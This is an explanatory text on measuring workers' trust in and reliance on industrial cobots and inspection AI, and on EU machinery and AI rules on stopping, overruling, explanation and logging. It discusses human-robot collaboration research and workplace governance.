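A maintenance assistant that suggests a test along with its advice may help technicians judge when to follow the advice, or technicians may simply like the assistant better. To tell the difference, a plant has to measure what workers believe about the assistant separately from what they do with its answers. Researchers usually measure belief with questionnaires, and sometimes estimate it from workers' movements or physiological signals. They measure reliance by comparing workers' decisions with the right answers.

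### What a questionnaire captures

Trust is a belief, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask people how much they trust the robot. In the review by Hopko and colleagues, 13 of the 20 experiments that measured trust in a robot used rating questionnaires.

A single question such as "Do you trust the robot?" works badly because one worker may be thinking of the gripper and another of the software. Researchers therefore build a *scale*, a set of statements about the same subject that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some statements are negative, so that someone who agrees with every statement doesn't get a high score.

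To validate a scale, researchers write more statements than they need, collect answers from many people and drop the statements that fit badly. *Factor analysis* then sorts the rest into groups whose answers rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha describes how well the statements within a group agree. If a group has k statements that vary about equally, and r is the average correlation between pairs of them,

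alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers usually want a trust questionnaire to have a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, of at least 0.7. Alpha rises with the number of statements. With an average correlation of 0.4 between statements, two statements give 0.57, four give 0.73 and nine give 0.86.

A high alpha shows that the statements measure the same thing, but that thing may not be trust. People's answers to ten statements about liking the robot would also be consistent with each other. Researchers therefore check whether scores change when the robot changes, and whether they correlate with scores on related scales.

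### Ten statements about a cobot

The best-known trust scale for industrial robots comes from Cranfield University. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2016), in *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration*, began by interviewing 21 people who had just taken steel pipes from two robots. All 21 talked about how the robots moved, and 20 about whether the robot and its gripper were reliable. The researchers turned the interviews into 24 statements, tested them on 155 other people who had each done a short assembly task with one of three industrial robots, and kept ten for the final scale.

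| Group | Statements | What they cover | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cooperation | 4 | Feeling safe, expecting no injury, not finding the robot's size intimidating | 0.80 |
| Robot and gripper reliability | 4 | Whether the robot does its job and the gripper holds on to parts | 0.71 |
| Motion and pick-up speed | 2 | Unease about how the arm moves and how fast the gripper works | 0.61 |

The alpha for motion is low mostly because motion has only two statements. By the formula above, their correlation is about 0.44, higher than the average of 0.38 in the reliability group.

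One of the discarded statements was "I was not concerned because the robot moved in an expected way". None of the remaining ten directly covers whether the worker can predict the robot's next move, and none covers the robot's reasons. An assembler could therefore give a cobot a high score because it is gentle and never drops anything, without knowing which boards it will bring her.

Each statement is worth one to five points, so totals range from 10 to 50. Charalambous and colleagues suggest that a total below 25 may mean that a worker doesn't trust the robot, and one close to 50 that she relies on it too much. But their scoring assumes a robot that never fails, and near-total trust in such a robot would be well calibrated. If the robot drops one board in twenty, even 40 may be too high. A plant therefore needs the robot's failure record to interpret the score.

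The 155 participants averaged about 41 after doing a simple task one to three times, so a plant can infer little about a new worker's experience from a score of 41. Small changes in a worker's score also mean little. *The development of a human factors tool for the successful implementation* (Charalambous, 2014), the thesis behind the scale, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points for total scores. If the alpha for the ten-statement scale is about 0.84, the value for a 13-statement draft, the random part of a worker's score has a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.84), or 2 points. Two of her scores then have to differ by about 5.5 points before a plant can be fairly sure that her trust has changed.

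The thesis also reports a check with people who knew industrial robots or automated manufacturing. They averaged 40.7, close to the original groups, but there were only three of them.

People can also read a statement differently from the way its writers meant it. Borboni, Pagani and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction*, gave the scale to 40 volunteers who had screwed together parts that a cobot brought them. Almost half said that the gripper did not look reliable, yet in response to another statement, people said that it seemed trustworthy. The scores alone could not explain this contradiction. When the researchers asked about it, participants said that they had at first feared the gripper would crush their fingers, but felt safe after doing the task. They had evidently answered one statement about their first impression and the other about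 the end of the session.

Charalambous and colleagues recommend repeating the questionnaire every four months and talking to workers whose scores are very low or very high. This is sensible, but it conflicts with their instructions, which assure workers that individual answers are anonymous. A worker who learns that a high score leads to a conversation about complacency may also answer differently next time.

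### A scale for transparency

Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, developed a scale called TOROS for what the cobot scale leaves out, namely whether people feel that they can understand and foresee a robot. It has 26 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7, and 1,223 people took part in its development. The researchers expected the answers to fall into four groups, for legibility, explainability, predictability and a general grasp of how the robot works. Factor analysis found three:

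- *Illegibility* (10 statements), such as "I am unsure what the robot does"
- *Explainability* (7 statements), about whether the robot's explanations are clear and useful
- *Predictability* (9 statements), such as "The robot's next steps are clear to me"

Illegibility here is much broader than legibility in the study of robot movement, because it also covers whether the robot's inner workings are a mystery. A cobot could therefore score badly even if its path quickly reveals its target.

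In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories covered every combination of high and low explainability, legibility and predictability, which let the researchers separate their effects. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each factor explained, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

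| What the researchers changed | Illegibility score | Explainability score | Predictability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 13% | 23% | 12% |
| Legibility | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Predictability | 7% | 4% | 7% |

Each change affected all three scores, and the effects were additive. Explanations raised the predictability score more than predictable behaviour did, though this may be only because the explanations were a stronger change than the others. Even so, workers who get good explanations from a cobot may report that it is predictable when they are no better at foreseeing its movements. To test this, the plant would have to stop the arm partway and ask workers where it is going.

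Better explainability and legibility raised both performance trust (the belief that the robot is capable and reliable) and moral trust (the belief that it is honest and well-meaning). Better predictability raised performance trust but had no detectable effect on moral trust, which seems reasonable, since a machine can behave regularly without seeming well-meaning. All three raised acceptance (people's willingness to use the robot), and none affected anxiety.

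In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either transparently or not. The transparent version scored 2.0 standard deviations higher on the whole transparency scale. Performance trust rose by 0.7, acceptance and moral trust each rose by 0.4, and anxiety fell by 0.3. Transparency therefore increases trust, but a large improvement in transparency scores may bring only a moderate gain in trust.

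The video experiment ran in English, German and Italian. Italian speakers' performance trust was 0.96 standard deviations higher than German speakers', a bigger difference than the one between the two videos. The transparency scale's statements fall into the same three groups in every language, but the same score doesn't mean quite the same thing in each. In a plant where the crew speaks several languages, it is safer to compare a worker's score with her own earlier scores than with her colleagues'.

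None of the 1,223 people worked with the robot they rated, and Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing the scale on people who do. The scale also measures only how people perceive explanations, so an inspection AI whose heatmaps always highlight a convincing but irrelevant solder joint could score very well.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

A questionnaire interrupts the work and records trust at only one moment. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate trust continuously from how people move. Their 14 participants, students and staff of a research institute, each held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt presented as a hazardous chemical. Each participant did this 16 times, while the software varied how long the arm took to arrive, how far it stayed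 from the body and how high it went. After every run except the first, participants chose whether they trusted the new movement or the best one so far more, which produced 210 comparisons.

Meanwhile, sensors recorded how closely the participant watched the task, how far her head moved from its starting position, how well her hand's speed matched the robot's, and how soon she started to move relative to the robot. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they estimated gaze from head direction, tilted by ten degrees.

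They also measured the robot's smoothness. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel when a bus driver suddenly stamps on the brake. The total for a movement is

J = ∫ j(t)² dt

where j(t) is the jerk at time t, and the smoothness score is

ρ = 1 − (J − J_min) / (J_max − J_min)

J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest totals the researchers allow for, each a squared jerk limit times a duration. The score is 1 for the smoothest movement and 0 for the roughest, so an arm whose total is a fifth of the way from J_min to J_max scores 0.8.

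Campagna and colleagues call this score "predictability" because earlier studies found that smooth movements match what people expect. But it doesn't measure whether a worker knows where the arm is going. A cobot that glides to the review tray when the assembler expected it to bring her a board would score as well as one that glides to her hand. Their legibility score rises as a path gets straighter, but in experiments by Dragan and colleagues, a bent path revealed the target sooner when two targets were close together.

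The software predicted which movement people preferred with 84% accuracy, but its accuracy in a factory would probably be lower. The researchers had only 210 comparisons, so they added 630 artificial ones, labelled according to the most similar real ones, and then more to balance the two answers. They describe splitting the data into training and test sets afterwards. If they did it in that order, most of the test cases were artificial and closely resembled training cases. They also don't report testing the software on people left out of the training data, though a factory would need it to work for each new worker.

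The differences between people may be the more useful result. Using Shapley values, a method of dividing credit that factories also apply to sensor readings, the researchers found that reaction time and attention to the task were the signals that mattered most. But one participant preferred a movement when she watched the task more closely, and another when she watched it less. A camera system that treated close attention as a sign of distrust would have been wrong about one of them. Smoother or straighter movements did not reliably make people prefer them, perhaps because people wanted the arm to be quick and direct.

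Preferences also don't directly measure absolute trust, as Campagna and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one worker's trust in two movements is 2 and 3 out of 10, and another's is 8 and 9. Both report preferring the second movement, although the first worker would rather not stand near the robot at all. Preferences don't show whether the robot deserves trust either. If a plant lets the software adjust the arm until workers prefer it, the workers may become more comfortable beside a robot that drops just as many beakers as before.

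### Signals from the body

Eye trackers, skin sensors and heart monitors can measure a worker's responses continuously, without questionnaires. In the experiments that Hopko and colleagues reviewed, researchers used them mainly to measure mental workload and anxiety. Skin conductance was the most common objective measure of anxiety, used in six studies. One study found no difference in heart signals between a stressful and a calm condition. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an attempt to measure trust itself with such signals. Researchers recorded brain, skin, breathing and eye signals from 50 people during a game, aiming to separate the trust people bring with them from the trust they learn by interacting.

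On a factory floor, it is hard to tell what caused a signal. Skin conductance also rises when somebody lifts a heavy part or stands near an oven. Long looks at the cobot may mean distrust, curiosity or conscientious checking. Hopko and colleagues also cite a study in which people who trusted a robot beyond a certain point looked less at their task, so less watching may mean confidence or neglect. These measures are most useful for showing that something has changed at a bench. Somebody then has to ask the worker what it was.

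### Two hundred parts and ten mistakes

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether a worker does this. Suppose an AI classifies 200 parts as good or faulty and gets 10 wrong. One worker always agrees with it. Another follows 171 of its 190 correct outputs and overrules 9 of the 10 wrong ones.

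| Measure | Worker who always agrees | Worker who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that are correct | 95% | 90% |
| Decisions that match the AI | 100% | 86% |
| Wrong outputs followed (over-reliance) | 100% | 10% |
| Correct outputs rejected (under-reliance) | 0% | 10% |
| Average of correct outputs followed and wrong outputs overruled | 50% | 90% |

The worker who always agrees with the AI is right more often, but she contributes nothing. If the AI got 40 parts wrong instead of 10, her accuracy would fall to 80%, while the worker who checks would still be right 90% of the time if she kept following and overruling the AI at the same rates.

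The worker who checks makes 20 mistakes, rejecting 19 correct outputs and following one wrong one, while the worker who always agrees follows 10 wrong ones. The plant's preference should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. If following a wrong output costs E and rejecting a correct one costs R, always agreeing costs 10E and checking costs E + 19R, so checking is cheaper when E is more than about 2.1 times R. That is probably true for a missed crack in a brake part, but probably not for a slightly crooked label.

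The share of decisions that match the AI is easy to calculate from the system's records, but it is the least informative measure in the table. A worker who overruled the AI on ten parts at random would match it on 95% of the parts, the same share as a perfect worker.

The 9 out of 10 also rests on very few cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%, compared with about 85% to 94% for the 171 of 190. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, so it takes longer to find out whether workers catch them.

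### What she thought before she saw the answer

The figures for the worker who checks don't show whether the AI changed her mind. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, points out that when somebody's decision matches correct advice, she may have recognised the advice as good or may simply have reached the same answer on her own. To separate the two, researchers ask for a judgement before showing the AI's answer, and then for a final one. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that use both judgements:

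relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements she changed to the AI's correct answer / all cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct first judgements she kept / all cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the worker who checks had first judged all 200 parts alone. Of the parts the AI judged correctly, she had 161 right and 29 wrong, and she changed 10 of those 29 after seeing its answer, which gives the 171. Of the parts the AI judged wrongly, she had 9 right and kept her judgement every time. Her relative self-reliance is 9/9, or 100%, and her relative AI reliance is 10/29, or 34%. She caught the AI's mistakes because she is a good inspector who rarely changes her mind, but her reluctance to change it also made her reject correct advice.

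A weaker inspector could produce the same final decisions. If she had been wrong at first on 49 of the 190 parts and corrected 30 of those decisions, her relative AI reliance would be 61%. She already uses the AI better than the first inspector and would gain more from practice at inspecting, while the first inspector would benefit from learning when the AI is more accurate than she is.

According to *Explain To Decide*, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance in the study that proposed these two measures. The radiologists' results with heatmaps fit this pattern.

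*Knowing About Knowing* also defines a simpler measure, accuracy on the cases where the person's first judgement and the AI disagreed. The worker who checks initially disagreed with the AI on 38 parts and ended up right on 19 of them, or 50%, which is no better than chance. She would have been right on 29 if she had always taken the AI's answer.

For advice in the form of a number, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

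weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a technician expects a pump to last 60 more days, the assistant predicts 100, and she then settles on 70, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. It measures how far the advice moved her estimate, but not whether the change was appropriate.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Among the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews, 13 measured over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. A claim that a display "improves reliance" may therefore mean only that people follow the AI more.

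### Which measure to use

| What the plant wants to know | Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the worker feel safe beside the cobot? | The ten-statement trust scale | A few minutes and honest answers |
| Does she feel that she can foresee and understand it? | The transparency scale | The same |
| Can she really foresee it? | Guesses about where a stopped arm was going | A short test at the bench |
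| Do more parts get the right verdict? | Share of correct final decisions | The true state of each part |
| Do the AI's mistakes get through? | Share of wrong outputs followed | Enough wrong outputs to count |
| Does she know when to change her mind? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Her judgement before she sees the AI's |
| Has something changed at this bench? | Gaze, reaction time, interventions | Sensors or records, and a follow-up conversation |

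These measures only partly agree. In some of the studies that Hopko and colleagues reviewed, people who trusted a robot more also used it more, and people who trusted it and knew it well intervened less. But trust and reliance diverged with the home-care robot and the remotely operated one. In the aluminium assembly study, skin sensors detected stress beside the cobot that novices' trust scores did not reflect.

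If a plant can use only one measure for an inspection AI, it should count how many wrong outputs workers follow and how many correct ones they reject, because these errors send defective parts to customers or good parts to scrap. For handovers between a cobot and a worker, a questionnaire makes more sense because discomfort is itself a harm.

### One session and a year of shifts

Most of this evidence comes from short sessions. The people who rated the cobot scale did their task one to three times, and 99 of the 155 had no experience with robots or automation. An assembler who handles 1,000 boards a shift for 220 shifts a year takes part in 220,000 handovers. If her cobot drops one board in 5,000, she would experience about 44 drops a year, while a session of 16 handovers has about a 0.3% chance of including one. A laboratory session can show how people react to a staged failure, but not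 how closely they still watch the arm after three months without a failure.

The participants also differ from the workforce. Workers in American machinery manufacturing are 44.7 years old on average, much older than the typical participant in the studies that Hopko and colleagues reviewed. Their review also cites earlier work in which older people tended to trust automation and robots less, so laboratory scores may overestimate a real crew's trust. Only 18 of the 61 papers described how they trained participants, and a worker with a week of training may behave quite differently from one with five minutes.

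Some things that stay constant in a single session also change over time. A worker who has let an AI inspect for a year may have become worse at inspecting by eye. Her first judgements would then be less accurate, and she would be less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, even if her trust score stayed at 41. Colleagues' stories and a bad night shift may change how she uses the machine, and she learns which mistakes the supervisor notices. In the pouring experiment, by contrast, researchers stood by throughout, which may well have made participants feel safer.

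A plant can collect some of this evidence itself. If workers follow around 10% of the AI's wrong outputs, the plant needs roughly 35 wrong outputs to estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. The inspection AI at the electronics bench produces 49 false alarms a shift, so one shift is enough to measure how workers handle them. It misses only two faulty boards a shift, so measuring how workers handle misses would take about 18 shifts and a careful second inspection of everything the AI passed. Adding known faulty boards that the AI misses would be quicker, as long as somebody removes them before shipping.

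Repeating the questionnaire every four months gives three scores a year, too few to show the effect of a software update in the second week. It makes more sense to give it shortly before each planned update and again a few weeks later, and to count wrong outputs over the same period.

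## Authority, training and legal duties when an agent joins a team

Counting the wrong outputs that workers follow shows a plant how well people and agent work together, but the plant still has to decide who may halt the cobot, who may pass a board that the inspection AI has rejected, and how much the agent may do with nobody checking. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will settle part of this when it applies from 20 January 2027. It covers cobots, mobile robots and humanoids, but not software that only schedules jobs or answers questions. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which can be a plant that builds a machine for its own use.

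### Starting, stopping, correcting and overruling

Under the regulation, stopping a machine takes priority over starting it. Every workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Starting the machine requires deliberate use of a control made for that purpose, although a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if that creates no hazard.

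The table adds a division of roles that would suit the electronics workstation. The regulation does not assign job titles, but it lets manufacturers restrict some functions to certain categories of operator.

| Action | Who might hold the authority | What the Machinery Regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the cobot | Anyone at the bench | A stop control at each workstation |
| Restart it | The assembler, once she has seen why it stopped | A deliberate action, except for harmless automatic restarts |
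| Change its speed or working area | A trained technician | No change that could create a hazard, whether a person or the machine makes it |
| Pass a board the AI has flagged | The assembler, after inspecting it | Nothing |
| Change the score at which the AI rejects boards | A quality engineer, who tells the bench first | Nothing |
| Change the order of jobs | The supervisor | Nothing |

The last three rows concern the decisions that most often affect an assembler's day. The plant has to write its own rules for these decisions and make them usable. An assembler who completes 1,000 boards in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, so with twenty half-minute stops she makes about twenty fewer boards. If the plant pays her by the board, she has a reason not to stop the arm even when she has the authority to. Paying her average rate during stops would remove that reason.

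Humanoid robots are difficult to stop safely. After a normal stop, the regulation requires the machine to cut power to the motors concerned. It also forbids emergency stops that create additional risks, and a machine must not drop what it is holding. A robot that balances on two legs falls over when its motors lose power, and it may be carrying something, such as a door panel. The regulation also allows an *operational stop*, in which the motors keep their power and the machine monitors that it stays still. A humanoid probably needs an operational stop followed by a controlled move into a stable position. Its co-workers need to know how long that takes.

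### Widening autonomy in stages

A plant can give an agent more freedom as evidence about it accumulates.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence the plant needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | It decides, but nobody acts on its decisions | How often it is right, for each type of job |
| Proposing | It suggests an action and a person approves it | How many wrong proposals people approve |
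| Supervised action | It acts, and somebody nearby can stop it | How often people step in, and which failures they miss |
| Limited independence | It handles listed jobs alone and passes on the rest | Whether results hold for new products, on other shifts and after updates |

At the second stage, an agent that was right 98% of the time while shadowing would still act wrongly on 20 of 1,000 jobs if the person approved everything.

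The amount of evidence a plant needs depends on how serious a failure would be. If a cobot completes n handovers without dropping a board, the plant can be 95% confident that its true drop rate is below about 3/n. Three shifts of 1,000 handovers each, with no drops, are therefore enough to show that it drops fewer than about one board in 1,000. Showing that it drops fewer than one in 100,000 takes 300 such shifts, which is more than a working year at one bench, or 30 shifts at ten identical benches. No plant could show this way that serious injuries are rarer than one in ten million handovers, because that would take 30 million handovers without one. Protection from injury therefore has to rest on a certified safety controller, whatever the agent's record.

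When an update changes how the agent behaves, the count of handovers has to start again from zero. If the supplier changes the cobot's software every month, one bench collects about 18,000 handovers between updates, too few to show a drop rate below about one in 6,000. The plant then has to choose between newer software and better evidence. It should also agree in advance which events send the agent back a stage, since a supervisor with a rush order has an incentive to blame a bad week on chance.

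Humanoids have gone through stages like these mostly on narrow tasks. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, humanoids from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. Its target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly, which would allow up to 900 misplaced parts in 90,000. That may be acceptable where a sensor can check each part before welding begins, but dropping one board in a hundred would be too many for a cobot working alongside people.

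Hyundai Motor Group has opened a centre at its plant in Georgia, in the United States, to train and test Atlas, the humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The centre replicates car production sites, began pilot operations in June 2026 and was fully operating by September, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. The group intends to use about 25,000 of the robots at Hyundai and Kia over the next few years. Under the plan it presented in January 2026, Atlas will start putting parts in order for the assembly line in 2028 and will be assembling components by 2030.

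That order makes sense, because a person can spot and swap a part in the wrong slot, while a badly fitted one may end up inside a finished car. A replica also lets engineers see failures before a worker is standing nearby, but it gives less evidence of how the crew will behave, because experienced assemblers take shortcuts and reach across each other in ways that test staff don't. Scale matters too, because if each of 25,000 robots made 1,000 movements in a shift and got one in 1,000 wrong, the group would have 25,000 errors to deal with every shift.

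### What workers negotiate

In June 2026, before the first robot arrived, 92% of Hyundai's workers in South Korea voted to authorise a strike and demanded a veto over the robots (Stan, 2026, *Hyundai robot strike*). Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, read the demand as milder than it sounded, because the union seemed to accept that the robots would come and wanted a deal to soften the effects on workers. Hyundai replied that its Atlas robot would appear first at its American plant, in 2028, and that the dispute was about pay and conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, on the Russian technology site iXBT).

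In August, Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production workers over two years and to deal with the introduction of new technology jointly with the union, according to 권 and 황 (2026) in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, a report on the Korean news site Newsway. They describe the settlement as a compromise that answers fears of job cuts with stable employment and sets up a framework for consultation. Consultation gives the union much less power than a veto would, and a Korean agreement does little for the workers in Georgia who will encounter Atlas first.

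These terms probably affect how workers treat a robot, though they don't make it more predictable. *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* (Pietrantoni, Favilla and colleagues, 2024) describes research on warehouse order picking, which found that workers often resist cobots because they fear losing their jobs and don't see what the robots offer them. An assembler who expects an arm to replace her has little reason to report how it could work better. A job guarantee addresses that fear directly, unlike a clearer display on the arm.

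In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of the *works council*, the employees' elected representatives, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration board decides. Courts read the rule broadly, and a cobot that logs the time of every handover can easily fall under it. Since 2021, the council has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. A works agreement on a cobot can therefore specify which logs the plant keeps, who may read them, and whether a supervisor may use them in a performance review.

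### Training and participation

Good evidence on how to prepare workers for these agents is scarce. Pietrantoni and colleagues questioned 31 technical experts from nine European countries about cobots in vehicle assembly, warehouses and vineyards. The experts asked for safety protocols suited to each sector, easy-to-use interfaces, and attention to workers' skills and how their jobs are changing. They also reported moderate to high trust in cobots, but this is weak evidence of how much assemblers trust the machines they work beside all day.

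One study found that workers preferred robots that help when needed to robots that take over the task or keep their distance. The difference was clearest in how workers saw their autonomy and job security. A plant could apply this by letting assemblers call the cobot for heavy lifts and do the rest themselves.

SEISMEC's *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026) describes a framework proposed by three researchers at University College Cork, in which fairness, trust and understanding influence one another. Even when an AI assigns jobs accurately, workers may ask whether the procedure is fair and whether they can challenge the result. The framework is plausible, but the researchers have not yet tested it. The strongest experimental support for involving workers comes from Bagheri and colleagues' study, in which people corrected a cobot's rules far more reliably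 when the cobot listed the parts it was considering.

The law requires little training. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to include instructions for training operators "if necessary". The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has a separate duty on *AI literacy*, which a 2026 amendment weakened. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

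For training to improve calibrated trust, the assembler needs to see the agent fail, which rarely happens in an introductory session. The trainer can place boards on the rack that have faults the AI is known to miss, let the cobot carry out a wrong order, and have the assembler practise stopping it. She should also practise overruling the scheduling agent, because people who have never used an authority tend to hesitate when they need it.

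### Handlers instead of users

Some philosophers think that experience of this kind could justify trusting a system whose reasons nobody can see. Nathan Gabriel Wood (2026) argues this for military and medical AI in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. He notes that people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds, and that they also trust dogs. A dog's handler can't explain how the animal reaches its decisions, but knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. Wood concludes that people who work with opaque AI should see themselves as *handlers* instead of users.

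Handlers in Wood's sense start working with the system while it is still in training. They see the data and the mistakes, and they try to trick or break the system to find its limits. They then stay with it in use, take part when technicians repair or retrain it, and are responsible for what it does. Wood compares two Labradors that both fetch on command. The one trained for hunting bolts after the object, while the guide dog first makes sure its owner is safe. Someone who knew only that both dogs fetch would not foresee this difference, and a plant that buys a trained robot knowing only its success rate is in the same position.

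The proposal is attractive for a factory because it involves the assembler when engineers set up the cobot. She would learn that the cobot has trouble gripping glossy boards before it drops one. She might also tell the engineers that boards arrive upside down on Fridays.

The analogy weakens when the software changes. A dog's habits don't change overnight, but an update can suddenly make a handler's two years of experience misleading. Wood would presumably answer that the handler should take part in the retraining. That is possible for a cobot that the plant trains itself, but not for a model that a supplier updates for thousands of customers at once. Wood also acknowledges that a mistake in networked AI can spread across many machines, while a dog's mistakes tend to be limited to a particular situation. If Hyundai's 25,000 robots share software, a handler's familiarity with one robot is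 poor protection against a fault in all of them.

Familiarity may also increase trust faster than it improves prediction. Wood admits in a footnote that pet owners aren't always good at predicting their animals' behaviour, and that doing so takes some technical knowledge. The participants who came to trust a cobot more after a block of trials with misleading signals illustrate this risk. A neural network can also be wrong without any outward sign, whereas a nervous dog usually shows that it is nervous.

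The assembler may also never see some rare faults during setup and testing. Suppose she works with the cobot for ten shifts, or 10,000 boards, and one type of fault occurs on average once in 5,000 boards. She has about a one in seven chance of never seeing it. If there are 20 types of fault this rare, she will probably miss two or three. Deliberate attempts to break the system would reveal some of these, which is the best reason to adopt that part of Wood's proposal.

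The most serious objection concerns responsibility. Wood wants clear lines of blame, but the handlers he describes can refuse to use a system they think is too dangerous, and an assembler with a quota rarely can. Holding her responsible for a cobot that other people bought, programmed and updated would shift blame to her without giving her control. A plant could still use joint training to teach her where the cobot fails, as long as it keeps testing the cobot and the people who can fix its faults remain responsible for them.

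### "What it is going to do and why"

Unlike Wood, the Machinery Regulation requires some machines to explain themselves. Section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, which contains the health and safety requirements, covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

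The duty is less strict than it appears because it is one of the ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The words "where relevant" leave room for judgement, and the reason is mentioned only as an example of what to communicate. The duty does not cover a cobot that follows a fixed program. It is less clear whether a robot counts as self-evolving if its maker trains the software once and then freezes it.

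Suppose the provision applies to the cobot at the electronics workstation, and the cobot is about to take a board to the review tray. Its display could give several kinds of reason for this.

| What the display shows | Does it answer "why"? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Review tray" | No, it only announces the action | The assembler can't tell a bad board from a misrouted one |
| "Review tray: solder score 62, limit 80" | Yes, with the value that triggered the movement | It doesn't explain the score |
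| The same, with a heatmap of the board | Yes, in more detail | The heatmap may mark the wrong joint |
| A sentence from a language model about a suspected cold joint | It reads like an answer | The model may have made up the reason |

The second version is the best minimum. The cobot's rule compares the score with the limit, so the stated reason is the actual cause of the movement. An engineer can confirm this by raising the score above 80 in a test and seeing whether the cobot brings the board to the assembler. The assembler also learns whom to ask, since a quality engineer sets the limit.

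Robots with learned movements can't give this kind of reason for the exact path of an arm. They can still report which order they are carrying out and where it came from, for example "blue plate, order 14, moved forward by the scheduler". A co-worker can act on that, but she has little use for an explanation of why the elbow bent to the left. The reason for a stop is often more useful than the reason for a movement. The message "Stopped: person behind scanner" would explain a protective stop that a colleague triggered out of her sight.

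The regulation also requires information that doesn't overload the operator, so the cobot should show reasons only for unusual actions.

The provision doesn't expressly require the reason to be faithful. An authority could argue that a false reason doesn't communicate why the machine acts, but no court has ruled on this. Harmonised standards, the official technical norms that show manufacturers how to comply, don't yet cover AI under the regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, in the meantime, manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards and take account of the state of science. A manufacturer who publishes a faithfulness test alongside the display would be in a good position on both counts.

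### Limits, records and updates

Section 1.2.1 adds firmer duties for the same group of machines. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible at all times to correct them to keep them safe. A safety controller can enforce the movement space, but the limits of the task are harder to establish because they depend on what the manufacturer writes. A specific task such as "move boards from rack to bench or tray" excludes far more actions than "general assistance in assembly" on a humanoid's data sheet, which excludes almost none.

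The machines must also record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions, and this data must remain available for one year. Records of safety software versions and of interventions in the machine must remain available for five years. All these records are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine complies. They would cover the scanner's decision to stop the arm, but probably not the decision to send a board to the tray. The recording requirement doesn't give the assembler a right to see the data on either decision. If a plant wants workers' safety representatives to read the logs after a near miss, it has to agree that with them separately.

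By law, the machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to show this information at any time in an easily accessible form. A safety representative can therefore check whether a cobot's safety software has changed since the day before. If a plant alters a machine, including by updating its software, in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee, and the change creates a hazard that requires new guards or other protection, the plant takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed.

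Section 1.3.7 requires manufacturers to account for the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, and to adapt their measures to whether people only share a space with it or work with it directly. This makes findings such as Koppenborg and colleagues' legally relevant, since a faster robot in their study raised people's effort even though it never touched them.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

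Until 2026, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act were both due to govern AI that keeps people safe around machines, such as a vision system that detects a hand near a gripper. The AI Act puts strict duties on *high-risk* systems. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of one of its annexes. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B.

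In exchange, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards on AI exist, a machine that meets the AI Act's standards counts as complying.

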